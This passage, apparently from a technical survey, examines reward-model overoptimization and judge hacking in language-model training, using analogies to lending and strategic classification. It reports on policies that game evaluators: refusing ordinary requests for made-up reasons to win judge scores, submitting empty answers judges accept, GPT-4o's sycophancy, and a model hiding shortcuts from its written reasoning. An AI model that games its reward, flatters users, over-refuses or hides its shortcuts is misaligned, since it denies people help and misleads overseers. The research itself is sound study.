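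Training a policy on heavy-tailed scores can fail in another way, even with a penalty for drifting from the original model. The usual measure of drift is the logarithm of the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one, averaged over the new policy's responses. Suppose the original model has a one-in-a-trillion chance of writing something that scores a million. Raising that chance to one in 100,000 adds 10 points to the average score but only about 0.00015 to the drift. Almost all other responses stay the same, so the average score rises but quality doesn't improve. If the tail fell exponentially, a score of a million would start out so improbable that raising its chance to one in 100,000 would add about 10 to the drift.

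Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist whenever the scores are heavy-tailed, but not that training will find them. Best-of-n can't produce one as easily, because choosing among n responses makes any particular response at most n times more likely. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of heavy tails, the average score under best-of-n grows no faster than a power of the logarithm of n.

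Limiting the scores to a fixed range keeps a rare response from having such a large effect on the average. *Nemotron-Cascade* squeezes rewards into the range from −1 to 1. Together with other measures, this raised the number of stable training steps from 350 to 950 with a small reward model, but made little difference with a much larger one. However, squeezing the scores doesn't change their order, so it can't improve best-of-n selection.

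A lender has both kinds of protection. No error can push an applicant's score above 100, the most the four-row scorecard can award. The lender also accepts everyone who scores 60 or more, so its losses depend on all of those applicants rather than on the highest scorer among thousands.

### When the applicants respond

So far the responses have stayed fixed while the evaluator scored them, but in *strategic classification* the people being scored can change their answers. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game in which one player publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. The other player sees the rule and may change the facts the rule uses, at a cost. The first player wants to classify people correctly according to their original facts.

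The paper's example is the number of books in a child's home, which predicts success at school. Suppose a school wants to admit children from homes with more than 100 books, a book costs $5, and a place is worth $400 to any family. A family will buy up to 80 books to get in, so with a cutoff of 100 the school would admit nearly everyone who started with more than 20. With a cutoff of 180, it would admit only those who started with about 100 or more.

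The school regains its accuracy, but qualified families now have to buy books they may never read. The method also requires the school to know the cost of a book and the value of a place. If some families value a place at $400 but can afford only $50, the new cutoff will reject many qualified children.

Hardt and colleagues give an efficient way to find a nearly optimal rule when the cost depends separately on where a person starts and ends, as it does with books. For general costs, they prove that finding even an approximately optimal rule is NP-hard, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this kind of hardness result to rules that only have to be better than similar ones.

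Lenders usually deal with such changes by refitting. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced a framework for predictions that change later data, including the outcomes being predicted. For instance, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A model is *stable* if refitting it to the data that result from its use returns the same model.

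Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated refitting settles on a unique stable model if

ε < γ / β

Here ε is the most the data can shift when the model's weights change by one unit. The penalty for wrong predictions, which the fitting procedure minimizes, must curve upward by at least γ in every direction, and β limits how quickly its slope can change as the weights or the data change. Each refit then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ.

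Suppose a lender gives θ points for a characteristic that applicants can change. As θ rises, a larger number of risky applicants acquire the characteristic, so refitting gives a new value of 10 − 0.5θ. Here ε is 0.5, which is below the γ/β of 1 for squared error, so the condition holds. Starting from 0, successive refits give 10, 5, 7.5 and 6.25, and the value settles at about 6.67. If applicants react more strongly, so that the new value is 10 − 1.2θ, the refits give 10, −2, 12.4 and −4.9, swinging more widely each time.

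Perdomo and colleagues also simulated a lender with data on 18,357 people. Applicants could change three of ten facts, such as how many credit lines they had open. Refitting settled within a few rounds when these facts were hard to change, but never settled when they were easy to change. A variant that adjusted the model a little at a time sometimes settled even though it did not meet the theoretical condition that guarantees settling. A developer who fails the condition therefore has no guarantee that refitting will settle, but it still may.

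A stable model isn't necessarily a good one, either. Perdomo and colleagues show that a stable model is close to the best one when the data shift little. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which the only stable model is the worst possible one, once we account for its effect on the data.

### From loan applicants to policies

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, point out that a developer who retrains a reward model on labels for the latest policy's responses does what a lender does when it refits its scorecard. But a loan applicant can change only a few facts, each with some effort or money, while a policy can change every word it writes. Wolf and colleagues trained their policy for 6,000 steps in each round. The table compares how well the assumptions hold.

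| Assumption | Loan applicants | A policy in training |
|---|---|---|
| The scored party reacts to a fixed score | Holds between refits | Holds within each round |
| The scorer knows what changes cost | Only roughly | Holds for the drift penalty, which the developer sets |
| A small change in the score causes a small change in behavior | Plausible when changes are expensive | Generally fails |
| The fitting penalty curves upward in every direction | Holds for logistic regression with a penalty on large weights | Fails for a neural network |
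| Changes leave true quality alone | Holds for unread books, but not for paying off debts | Fails, since training should improve responses |

Small changes in a reward model can have large effects because, in theory, full training multiplies a response's probability by exp(reward / penalty), where the penalty is the weight on drift. Wolf and colleagues used a penalty of 0.0001. At that value, if two responses start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.001, the one with the higher reward ends up about 22,000 times as likely. If refitting the reward model reverses that difference, the odds reverse too. With a penalty of 0.1, the ratio would be only 1.01, but the policy would also learn much less from the reward. Real training stops well short of the theoretical limit, so the effect is less extreme.

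The school's remedy of raising the cutoff doesn't carry over either. It works because the school wants to recover the family's original number of books. A developer wants a better response from the policy, not the original one. The developer also has no cutoff to raise, since training favors whichever responses score higher than the rest.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan's *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) reverses the roles, so that the policy moves first and the reward model adapts to the policy's responses. Those responses become the next round's training data and so affect the policy's future rewards, but ordinary training ignores this effect. Gauthier and colleagues argue that a policy can therefore exploit an error in the reward model and produce data that reinforce the error when the developer retrains the model. In their small experiments, this was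 especially likely when the reward model was too simple to represent true quality.

Their proof requires a fitting penalty that curves upward in every direction, so it doesn't directly cover neural reward models. It also doesn't show that retraining usually makes things worse. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, retraining reduced overoptimization, mostly in the first three rounds.

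## What happens when models are trained on an evaluator's score

Theorems can show that training on a flawed score may go wrong, but researchers need experiments to find out whether it does with real models. They have to measure quality repeatedly as the policy changes, using a measure that isn't used in training. Paying people to do this would be very expensive, so researchers usually use another model or problems with known answers.

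### A model in place of the raters

The best-known design comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The researchers, then at OpenAI, treated the scores of a six-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the true quality of a response. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on these labels, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against a proxy, either by training a policy or by best-of-n selection, and scored the results with the gold model.

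With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. Gao and colleagues found formulas for how far the gold score rises above its starting level. If d is the square root of the drift from the original model, measured in the usual way, then

best-of-n: gain = d × (α − β × d)

training: gain = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α reflects how fast quality improves at first, and β how much the proxy's errors reduce the gain later. Suppose α is 0.8 and β is 0.2. With best-of-n, the gain is greatest when d is α/(2β), or 2. Choosing among n responses produces a drift of ln n − (n − 1)/n, and d is the square root of that drift. It reaches 2 at about 147 responses, where the gain is 0.80 standard deviations of the gold score. Choosing among 10 responses gains 0.67, and choosing among 60,000 gains only 0.53.

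Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. That is a harder test than Meehl asked for, because the new cases were far outside the range of the old ones.

Larger proxies and more labels both led to better gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly did better than guessing. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same drift.

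Normally distributed errors of constant size can't explain the fall, because quality would then keep rising with the score, as in the earlier selection example. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy will keep rewarding length even when extra length no longer improves the answer.

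Gao and colleagues also tested a penalty on drift, which Ouyang and colleagues had used to limit overoptimization. It had the same effect as stopping training early. At any given drift, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings, but Liu and colleagues later found that a drift penalty didn't prevent overoptimization in their experiments either.

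The formula for training can also be used to estimate the gain from retraining the reward model. If a developer covers the distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, then each round gains (d/k) × (α − β × ln(d/k)). Together, the k rounds gain β × d × ln k more than a single round. With α at 0.4, β at 0.1 and d at 10, one round gains 1.70 and four rounds gain 3.08. This assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round, which Gao and colleagues didn't test. But because the extra gain is proportional to ln k, each added round contributes less than the one before, which fits Wolf and colleagues' finding that retraining helped mostly in the first three rounds.

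How far a developer can safely push a policy also depends on the number of labels. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the drift or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever was smaller. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm, which raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the drift a developer allows should grow in line with that logarithm. Insurers do something similar with credibility weighting, which gives a class's own record more weight as insurance policies accumulate, though their evidence improves much faster.

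Some newer methods train the policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, but they have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for how quality changes during training also fits these methods, with quality measured by GPT-4's verdicts.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge a limitation of their design: it measures the gap between the proxy and the gold model's labels, but not the gap between those labels and what people want. Any mistake the gold model makes is therefore treated as correct.

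### Judges with equal agreement and unequal results

Liu and colleagues applied the same design to language-model judges. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They used its scores for about 164,000 responses to train smaller judges from the Qwen3 family. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned in writing first. Most of the reasoning judges began by imitating the gold judge's written reasoning. Other reasoning judges learned only by trial and error, rewarded for scoring close to the gold judge.

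Before training any policies, the researchers measured how closely each judge agreed with the gold judge on a separate set of 738 examples. In the table, 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance agreement.

| Judge | Agreement with the gold judge | What happened to policies trained on it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Overoptimization |
| The same, with rubrics | 89.7 | Overoptimization |
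| 8 billion, reasoning learned by trial and error | 86.0 | Overoptimization |
| 4 billion, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 85.9 | High gold scores at the end |
| 8 billion, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 89.3 | High gold scores at the end |

The two judges with agreement of 86.0 and 85.9 would look interchangeable in an agreement study, but policies trained on one ended up with poor gold scores and policies trained on the other with excellent ones. Policies trained on the judge with the highest agreement also ended up with poor gold scores. Nearly every policy eventually scored close to the maximum of 9 from the judge that trained it, so that score could not be used to identify the failures either.

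With larger non-reasoning judges, the gold score peaked higher and fell later, as Gao and colleagues had found with larger proxies. Longer reasoning also helped. Overoptimization was less severe with a judge that wrote about 200 tokens before scoring than with one that wrote about 43.

Rubrics helped the judges agree with the gold judge but didn't help the policies. The gold judge wrote a rubric for each prompt, and these rubrics raised the agreement of a 14-billion-parameter judge with no special training from 41.7 to 60.9. For the trained judge in the table, the rubrics raised agreement by about two points, and policies trained on it still overoptimized. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. A rubric tells the judge what to look for but doesn't remove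 a bias toward, say, long or self-assured answers, so training can still raise the score through the bias alone.

The apparently successful policies were exploiting the gold judge. Liu and colleagues read 100 responses from one of them and found that it consistently refused ordinary requests for made-up reasons and added text endorsing the refusal. The judge gave these responses high scores, even though its instructions already included rules against such manipulation. The researchers rewrote the instructions several times to target this trick, but it still worked.

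The trick also worked on a judge that was not part of the experiment. Arena-Hard is a benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares a model's responses with those of a baseline model. The policy Liu and colleagues had trained from the small model Llama 3.1 8B scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, but only 39.1% on the benchmark's difficult prompts. Another policy, trained on a judge that compared responses in pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the difficult prompts, almost the same as OpenAI's o3. It also relied on text meant to mislead the judge. Policies trained from two other base models didn't reach the same level.

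Liu and colleagues' result seems to reflect shared error. The reasoning judges were trained on the gold judge's reasoning, so they probably learned its errors too. A policy that exploited the smaller judge also exploited the gold judge, whose score rose along with the score it was meant to check. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) describes a related process in which training turns a judge's mild tendency into a firm rule in the policy. Doubt shared by several judges can become refusal in the policy, so using a panel of judges doesn't prevent this.

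### More accepted answers and fewer correct ones

Mathematics problems allow a cleaner test because the right answer doesn't depend on any judge. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) trained two small policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on grade-school word problems. The judge was given the problem and the policy's solution but not the right answer, and the policy's reward depended on the judge's confidence that the solution was correct. Every few training steps, Wang tested the policy on 200 new problems.

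The table shows results for the smaller policy before training and after 150 steps, averaged over repeated runs. The last row is a control, in which the reward depended on the true answer.

| What gave the reward | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen judge, 1.5 billion parameters | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen judge, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen judge, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
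| Llama judge, 8 billion | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| OLMo judge, 7 billion | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |
| True answers | – | 33% → 32% |

Anyone who relied on the 3-billion-parameter judge's verdicts would have thought the policy had improved enormously, when it had got worse. Across all 12 combinations of policy and judge, average accuracy never rose by more than 4 percentage points. Wang's policies barely improved, whereas Gao and colleagues' policies improved before they declined.

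Most of the accepted mistakes were ordinary. In one example, the policy correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the answer. The closest equivalent in lending is a risky applicant who looks sound on paper, but here training produces more such answers at every step.

In the control, which trained the policies on true answers, the larger policy's accuracy on 500 new problems rose by 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the same procedure could improve that policy when the reward was accurate. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, which is too little to distinguish from no change. It might not have improved within 150 steps under any reward, so its lack of progress can't be attributed to the judges. The judge is more likely to have caused the fall to 25%, since the control ended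 at 32% on the same problems, but Wang ran the control only twice.

Accuracy during training also made the smaller policy appear to learn more than it did. When it trained with the 3-billion-parameter judge, its share of correct answers on the practice problems rose from 24% to 39% before falling again. But the policy picked its words with some randomness during training, whereas in the tests it always picked the most probable word. Wang found that training had mostly made the policy more likely to give the answers it already gave most often. After 50 steps, its accuracy on the new problems had risen by 13 points when it picked words with some randomness, but had hardly changed when it always picked the most probable word.

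Wang measured how often each judge, before training, gave a right answer a higher score than a wrong one. Judges that were better at this tended to accept fewer wrong answers later. Across the 12 combinations, the correlation between this accuracy and how deeply the policy had fooled the judge was −0.69. But two judges that both ranked the right answer higher about 84% of the time ended up with different false-positive rates. For the smaller policy, the Llama judge's rate rose from 28% to 76%, and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge's rose from 27% to 86%.

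Wang's judges had at most 8 billion parameters and answered with a single word, without reasoning. Much stronger judges would catch a wrong sum. The study is better evidence of what happens when a judge can't reliably solve the problem itself, as will also happen to strong judges on hard enough problems.

### Which flaw a policy exploits first

Judges usually have several flaws, and an agreement study is a poor guide to which ones matter. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict this before training. They collected 14 kinds of empty response that contain no mathematical work but that some judges mark as correct, even with the right answer in front of them. For each kind, they calculated

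exposure = responses per training step × share of responses of this kind × share of these that the judge accepts

Suppose each training step samples 256 responses. If 4% are of one kind and the judge wrongly accepts half of those, that kind has an exposure of 256 × 0.04 × 0.5, or about 5.1 accepted responses per step. If another kind makes up 1% of responses and the judge wrongly accepts 90% of them, its exposure is about 2.3. Training should reinforce the first kind sooner, even though the judge wrongly accepts a larger share of the second. Insurers similarly predict claims by multiplying the number of insured cars by the accident rate.

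Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy in 36 runs, using seven judges. In 12 of the runs the policy began exploiting a flaw, and in all 12 the first flaw it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone would have identified that flaw in 6 runs, and the policy's starting habits alone in 2. Exploitation also began sooner when exposure was higher, usually after the policy had collected several hundred rewards for that kind of response.

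In one comparison, choosing the more accurate judge would have meant choosing the one that the policy exploited more often. That judge was a further-trained version of the other, and the training had raised accuracy on the policy's ordinary answers from 93.3% to 97.9%. The policy exploited the further-trained judge in all three runs and the original in only one of three. The training had also made the judge more likely to accept some empty answers. Ordinary answers almost never include these, so a test on ordinary answers probably could not have revealed the problem.

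Exploitation happened only on hard problems. Training rescales each reward against the others for the same prompt, so a reward has more effect when it is rare. An accepted response gets +2.65 if it is the only one of eight that the judge accepts, but only +0.58 if the judge accepts six. On a hard problem, an empty response may be the only one rewarded, whereas on an easy problem many correct responses are rewarded too. Developers want to train on hard problems because the policy has the most to learn from them.

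The flaws were real, but Lyu and colleagues deliberately taught the policy to produce the empty responses. In the main runs, they did this by replacing about a quarter of the examples in a preparatory round of training with empty responses. Without this step, only 19 of about 175,000 responses were of these kinds, far too few for training to reinforce, and the policy did not start exploiting the flaws in any of three control runs. In a milder version, two kinds made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and the researchers chose pairs for which exposure and one of the simpler methods gave different predictions. The prediction based on exposure was correct in all six runs. The study therefore supports the rule for predicting which flaw a policy will exploit first, but it doesn't measure how often policies exploit flaws when nobody has planted the behavior.

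Fixing one flaw didn't help for long. In four more runs, the researchers blocked one kind of empty response, much as ETS filtered out essays that had fooled e-rater. In the two runs where they blocked the kind the policy had exploited first, it exploited another kind only 10 or 20 steps later than before. In three of the four runs, exposure predicted which flaw the policy would exploit first.

Newer judges may have fewer of these flaws. Lyu and colleagues also checked a recent model with 27 billion parameters, and it accepted each of the 14 kinds on at most 1.5% of problems. But a developer can calculate exposure only for flaws that someone has already listed, and no one had listed the refusals that fooled Liu and colleagues' gold judge until the researchers read them.

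### Two cases from developers

These experiments used small policies and deliberately simple conditions. Developers' accounts of training large models can show that the same kinds of failure happen in practice and get past existing checks, but not how common those failures are, because developers choose which ones to describe. The accounts also rarely isolate the cause, since a company under pressure to release a product seldom trains a second model that differs in only one respect.

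OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing it on April 28.

OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept the flattery in check. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and doesn't report how much each change contributed, so the case can't show that the thumbs data caused the problem. The data could have done so, however, because a click records whether someone liked a response at the time, and people often like to hear that they are right. In an earlier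 statement, reposted on OpenAI's forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted to focusing too much on short-term feedback. A model could predict the clicks perfectly without measuring whether a response was good, just as the hospital score predicted costs instead of illness.

In OpenAI's checks before launch, the model did well on test questions, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could confirm or dismiss their concern. It launched the model anyway because the test scores and user feedback were good, and later said this was the wrong decision.

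The choice was reasonable, given how badly people did in experiments when they overrode a formula. But people in those experiments mostly had the same facts that went into the formula, while OpenAI's testers had talked to the model and noticed something that none of the metrics covered, so this is a plausible case of Meehl's broken leg. One case doesn't prove that testers should usually overrule the metrics. To know that, OpenAI would need to count all the launches that made testers uneasy, including those that went well, and a launch that goes well doesn't get a public explanation. OpenAI has since promised to block launches over problems with a model's behavior, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the metrics look good.

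The other case is training directly on the reasoning a model writes while it works on a problem. Google analyzed a small run in which this had happened and found that the model took more shortcuts without mentioning them. A shortcut here is a way to get a high score without doing the task properly. The finding comes from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

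During training, words about shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features typical of shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was taking fewer shortcuts.

The 61% is a count of words, so it doesn't mean that the model mentioned 61% fewer shortcuts. If it took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, it would have mentioned about 89 and about 80 of them, respectively. Most of the drop in wording must then have come from saying less about each shortcut, or from no longer discussing shortcuts when it hadn't taken any.

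Google has better evidence about the cause than OpenAI does. In a comparable run with the model's reasoning hidden, the frequency of words about shortcuts stayed roughly constant. Google takes this as evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the drop. But the run with that pressure was small and was not part of any model Google released, so the size of the effect could be quite different in a larger run.

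## Trials of actuarial safeguards on learned evaluators

Lenders, insurers and examination boards apply safeguards to their scores, and researchers have adapted several of these to learned evaluators. Most trials measured whether a safeguard brought an evaluator closer to human labels. Only a few trained a policy and checked how good it was. That test is more important, since two of Liu and colleagues' judges agreed equally well with the gold judge but produced very different policies.

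### Separate criteria

A scorecard awards points for each fact separately, so a good impression of one fact can't influence the points for another. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes software that does the same with rubrics. It asks a language model about one criterion at a time, adds up the weights of the criteria the response meets, and divides by the total available.

Suppose two judges apply the burn rubric from the opening section to a response that recommends running water, warns against ice, and ends with "get help if it looks bad".

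| Criterion | Weight | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends cooling under running water | 4 | met | met |
| Warns against ice | 3 | met | met |
| Explains when to see a doctor | 3 | met | not met |
| Score | 10 | 10 | 7 |

Anyone can check the addition, but 3 of the points depend on whether a neural network classifies "if it looks bad" as an explanation.

Judges differ on such questions fairly often. Rao and Callison-Burch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash apply 931 criteria to reports by three AI research systems. The two judges gave the same verdict 78.5% of the time overall, with 74.2% agreement on criteria that experts had marked as nice to have and about 81% on more important ones. If disagreements were independent across criteria, two such judges would match on all three criteria of the burn rubric for about 48% of responses (0.785³).

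Both judges ranked the three systems in the same order overall. They agreed on the full order for only 15 of the 65 individual questions, where about 11 would be expected by chance. Training usually compares responses to the same prompt, so the per-question figure is more relevant.

Separating the criteria can also cause mistakes. A chemistry question gave about two points for fully explaining a relationship and one for partly explaining it. On the "partly" criterion, the judge matched the human graders for only 5 of 32 students, mostly because it gave credit where they hadn't. The graders may have treated the two criteria as alternatives, but a judge given only "partly explains" has no reason to withhold the point from a full explanation. In their later comparison of judges, Rao and Callison-Burch found no clear difference in accuracy between judging criteria one at a time and all at once.

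After a small policy was trained on Autorubric scores, its average score on 81 test prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795. The same prompts were used to pick the best of ten checkpoints, which probably exaggerates the gain. When another judge graded fresh responses, the gain was 0.023, too small to distinguish from zero. Scores improved most on criteria about style, phrasing and format.

### Whether the weights matter

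Dawes found that equal weights often predict as well as carefully chosen ones, and results from some rubric studies are consistent with this. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) held the criteria and verdicts fixed, varied only the weighting, and found no consistent improvement. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) tried four alternative weightings, and none changed the ranking of the three agents it compared.

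*RUBAS* (2026) compared policies trained with one fixed set of weights to policies trained with weights that the judge wrote for each task. The fixed-weight policies scored 0.1 to 3.0 points higher on safety and about the same on usefulness. However, the researchers chose the fixed weights, which were not necessarily equal.

Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, found the opposite. Their method has a language model compare the criteria two at a time and turns the comparisons into weights. These weights matched human preferences better than equal weights across six benchmarks, and also produced better policies. In one of their examples, the question is the capital of France and the criteria are correctness, a heading and a friendly closing. Under equal weights, a wrong answer that meets the other two criteria beats a correct answer that meets neither. If correctness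 counts three times as much as each of the others, the weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the correct answer wins by 0.6 to 0.4.

Dawes's arithmetic can explain both results. Suppose three unrelated criteria vary equally. If the right weights are 2, 1 and 1, totals with equal weights correlate at 0.94 with the right totals. If the right weights are 10, 1 and 1, the correlation is only 0.69. Equal weights are therefore reasonable for criteria of similar importance, but not when one criterion is essential. A developer could make the essential criterion a requirement, as loan officers do when they reject an application as soon as it fails one test.

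Experts don't always choose good weights either. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) compared the weights in 48 expert-written rubrics with a panel's view of which criteria were necessary. The average correlation was about 0.2, and it was negative in 10 of the rubrics.

Fitting the weights to labels is closer to what a lender does. *JudgeProfile* (2026) took six attributes of a response and either fitted weights for them or gave the attributes to the judge as a rubric. Depending on the judge, the fitted weights matched held-out labels 1.75 to 2.80 percentage points more often than the rubric did. The gain is small but consistent with Dawes's advice to let experts choose the facts and a formula combine them.

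Equal weights may not give criteria equal influence if developers add up the judge's confidence in each criterion instead of its yes-or-no verdicts, as some do. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* that meeting some criteria raises a judge's confidence score more than meeting others. If meeting one criterion raises the score by 20 on average and meeting another raises it by 5, the first counts four times as much.

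Fan and colleagues used the true labels to rescale the scores so that every criterion had the same average effect, and this made the rankings worse. The share of groups of responses in exactly the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. Multiplying the scores of a criterion with a small average effect by four also multiplies their random errors by four. Limiting extreme scores worked better, both for ranking responses and as a reward for training a policy to write.

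### Testing the rubric itself

A lender starts with hundreds of candidate facts and uses old accounts to find the few worth keeping. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) used human preferences in a similar way. A language model compared the responses in each of 1,000 pairs and listed qualities that distinguished them. The researchers merged thousands of these suggestions and kept 20, favoring the most frequent.

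A judge using these 20 criteria picked the response people preferred 65.0% of the time, compared with 67.5% to 68.7% for rubrics made by other methods. Frequency was a poor guide for choosing criteria. Length, for example, distinguishes many pairs, but people may prefer the longer response in only about half of them. When Roy and colleagues instead chose criteria on which the preferred response usually scored higher, accuracy rose to 68.6%.

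They also tested how easy each criterion was to exploit. One language model wrote responses meant to score well on a criterion while violating its purpose. The judge scored them, and another model, which couldn't see the scores, decided whether each high-scoring response was an exploit. The researchers then reworded the weak criteria, for example by capping the score for responses with a certain flaw.

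| Rubric | Preferred response chosen | Successful attacks | Agreement among judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent criteria | 65.0% | 46.4% | 0.531 |
| Criteria chosen by preference | 68.6% | 43.2% | 0.499 |
| Reworded, keeping judges in agreement | 64.9% | 36.0% | 0.519 |
| Reworded without that limit | 64.8% | 29.9% | 0.488 |

Rewording cut the rate of successful attacks by more than a fifth and left accuracy on ordinary pairs almost unchanged, so an agreement study would not have shown the benefit. The attack rates are approximate, because a majority of human annotators confirmed only 72.7% of the exploits that the checking model flagged. Roy and colleagues did not train a policy on any of these rubrics.

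*The Coverage Selection Gap* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) studied rubrics for legal and financial reviews of companies. The system read the documents for a task and proposed between 336 and 478 criteria, which covered 87.6% of those in an expert's rubric. When it had to choose 60 without seeing the expert's rubric, coverage fell to 34.9%. Choosing 60 with the expert's rubric in view could keep coverage at 87.6%, so the system had found most of the right criteria but could not tell which they were.

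The study's ranking method favored criteria that resembled many others in the pool, so it tended to select near-duplicates. A better method might close much of the gap. The study also covered only four test tasks, and a language model decided which criteria matched, without human checks. Still, its result is consistent with Roy and colleagues' first attempt. How often a model proposes a criterion is a poor guide to its importance, and a rubric writer without labels has no equivalent of the lender's old accounts.

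### Recalibrating against human ratings

A scorecard can keep ranking applicants correctly after its scores stop matching the true odds of repayment. The lender can then leave the points unchanged and re-estimate the odds for each total. Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues (2025) took a similar approach in *Quantitative LLM Judges*. They left the judge unchanged, converted its written explanation into a list of numbers, and fitted a regression that predicts a person's rating from those numbers and the judge's score.

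The table shows results for two small judges, with regressions fitted to about 860 human ratings of summaries and 2,030 of assistants' replies. Rank correlation measures how closely the scores' ranking of responses matches people's ranking.

| Judge and material | Average squared error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Prometheus, summaries | 6.35 → 2.63 | 0.32 → 0.29 |
| Llama, summaries | 4.70 → 2.70 | 0.21 → 0.18 |
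| Prometheus, replies | 2.23 → 1.43 | 0.15 → 0.24 |
| Llama, replies | 2.19 → 1.37 | 0.19 → 0.24 |

The errors fell sharply, but mostly because the scores moved to the right general level. For Prometheus on summaries, the corrected scores explain only about a tenth of the variation in human ratings. Giving every summary the average human rating would therefore produce an error of about 2.9, nearly as good as the corrected scores' 2.63. The ranking of summaries became slightly worse.

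For training, the ranking of responses matters more than their absolute scores. Because Liu and colleagues' procedure scores responses relative to one another, it cancels any correction that only shifts or stretches the scores. Recalibration is more useful for reporting an average quality score or applying a cutoff.

Sahoo and colleagues also corrected judgments that compared two responses. When one response contained a deliberate flaw, accuracy rose from 64.8% to 78.3% for Prometheus and from 61.5% to 80.0% for Llama. On a dataset labeled by GPT-4, the same method barely improved Prometheus's accuracy and lowered Llama's. All these results measure agreement with labels, not the effect on a policy.

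### Referring unfamiliar cases

Some lenders send applicants in a gray band to a loan officer, and Texas sends answers to a person when its engine has low confidence. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) built a similar safeguard for training, in which a reward model sends difficult pairs to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that reasons before answering.

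A reward model can be uncertain because people disagree about a pair or because its training data had few similar pairs. Xu and colleagues refer only the unfamiliar pairs to a stronger judge, since it can't settle a real difference in taste. They estimate unfamiliarity, which a standard reward model doesn't flag, from the number of similar pairs in the training data. In the simplest case, with a single feature and evenly balanced pairs, n similar pairs reduce the uncertainty from 1 to 4/(n + 4). This equals 1 − Z in the insurer's credibility formula, with k equal to 4.

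The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench, a set of 11,943 comparisons designed to mislead reward models with differences in style.

| Pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Most unfamiliar pairs | Same number at random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| All | 88.1% | 88.1% |

Referral helped far more here than in the cascades that Rao and Callison-Burch tested, because DeepSeek-R1 was 20 points more accurate than the reward model. Most of the gain came from using the better judge more often. Choosing the unfamiliar pairs for referral added at most 5 points.

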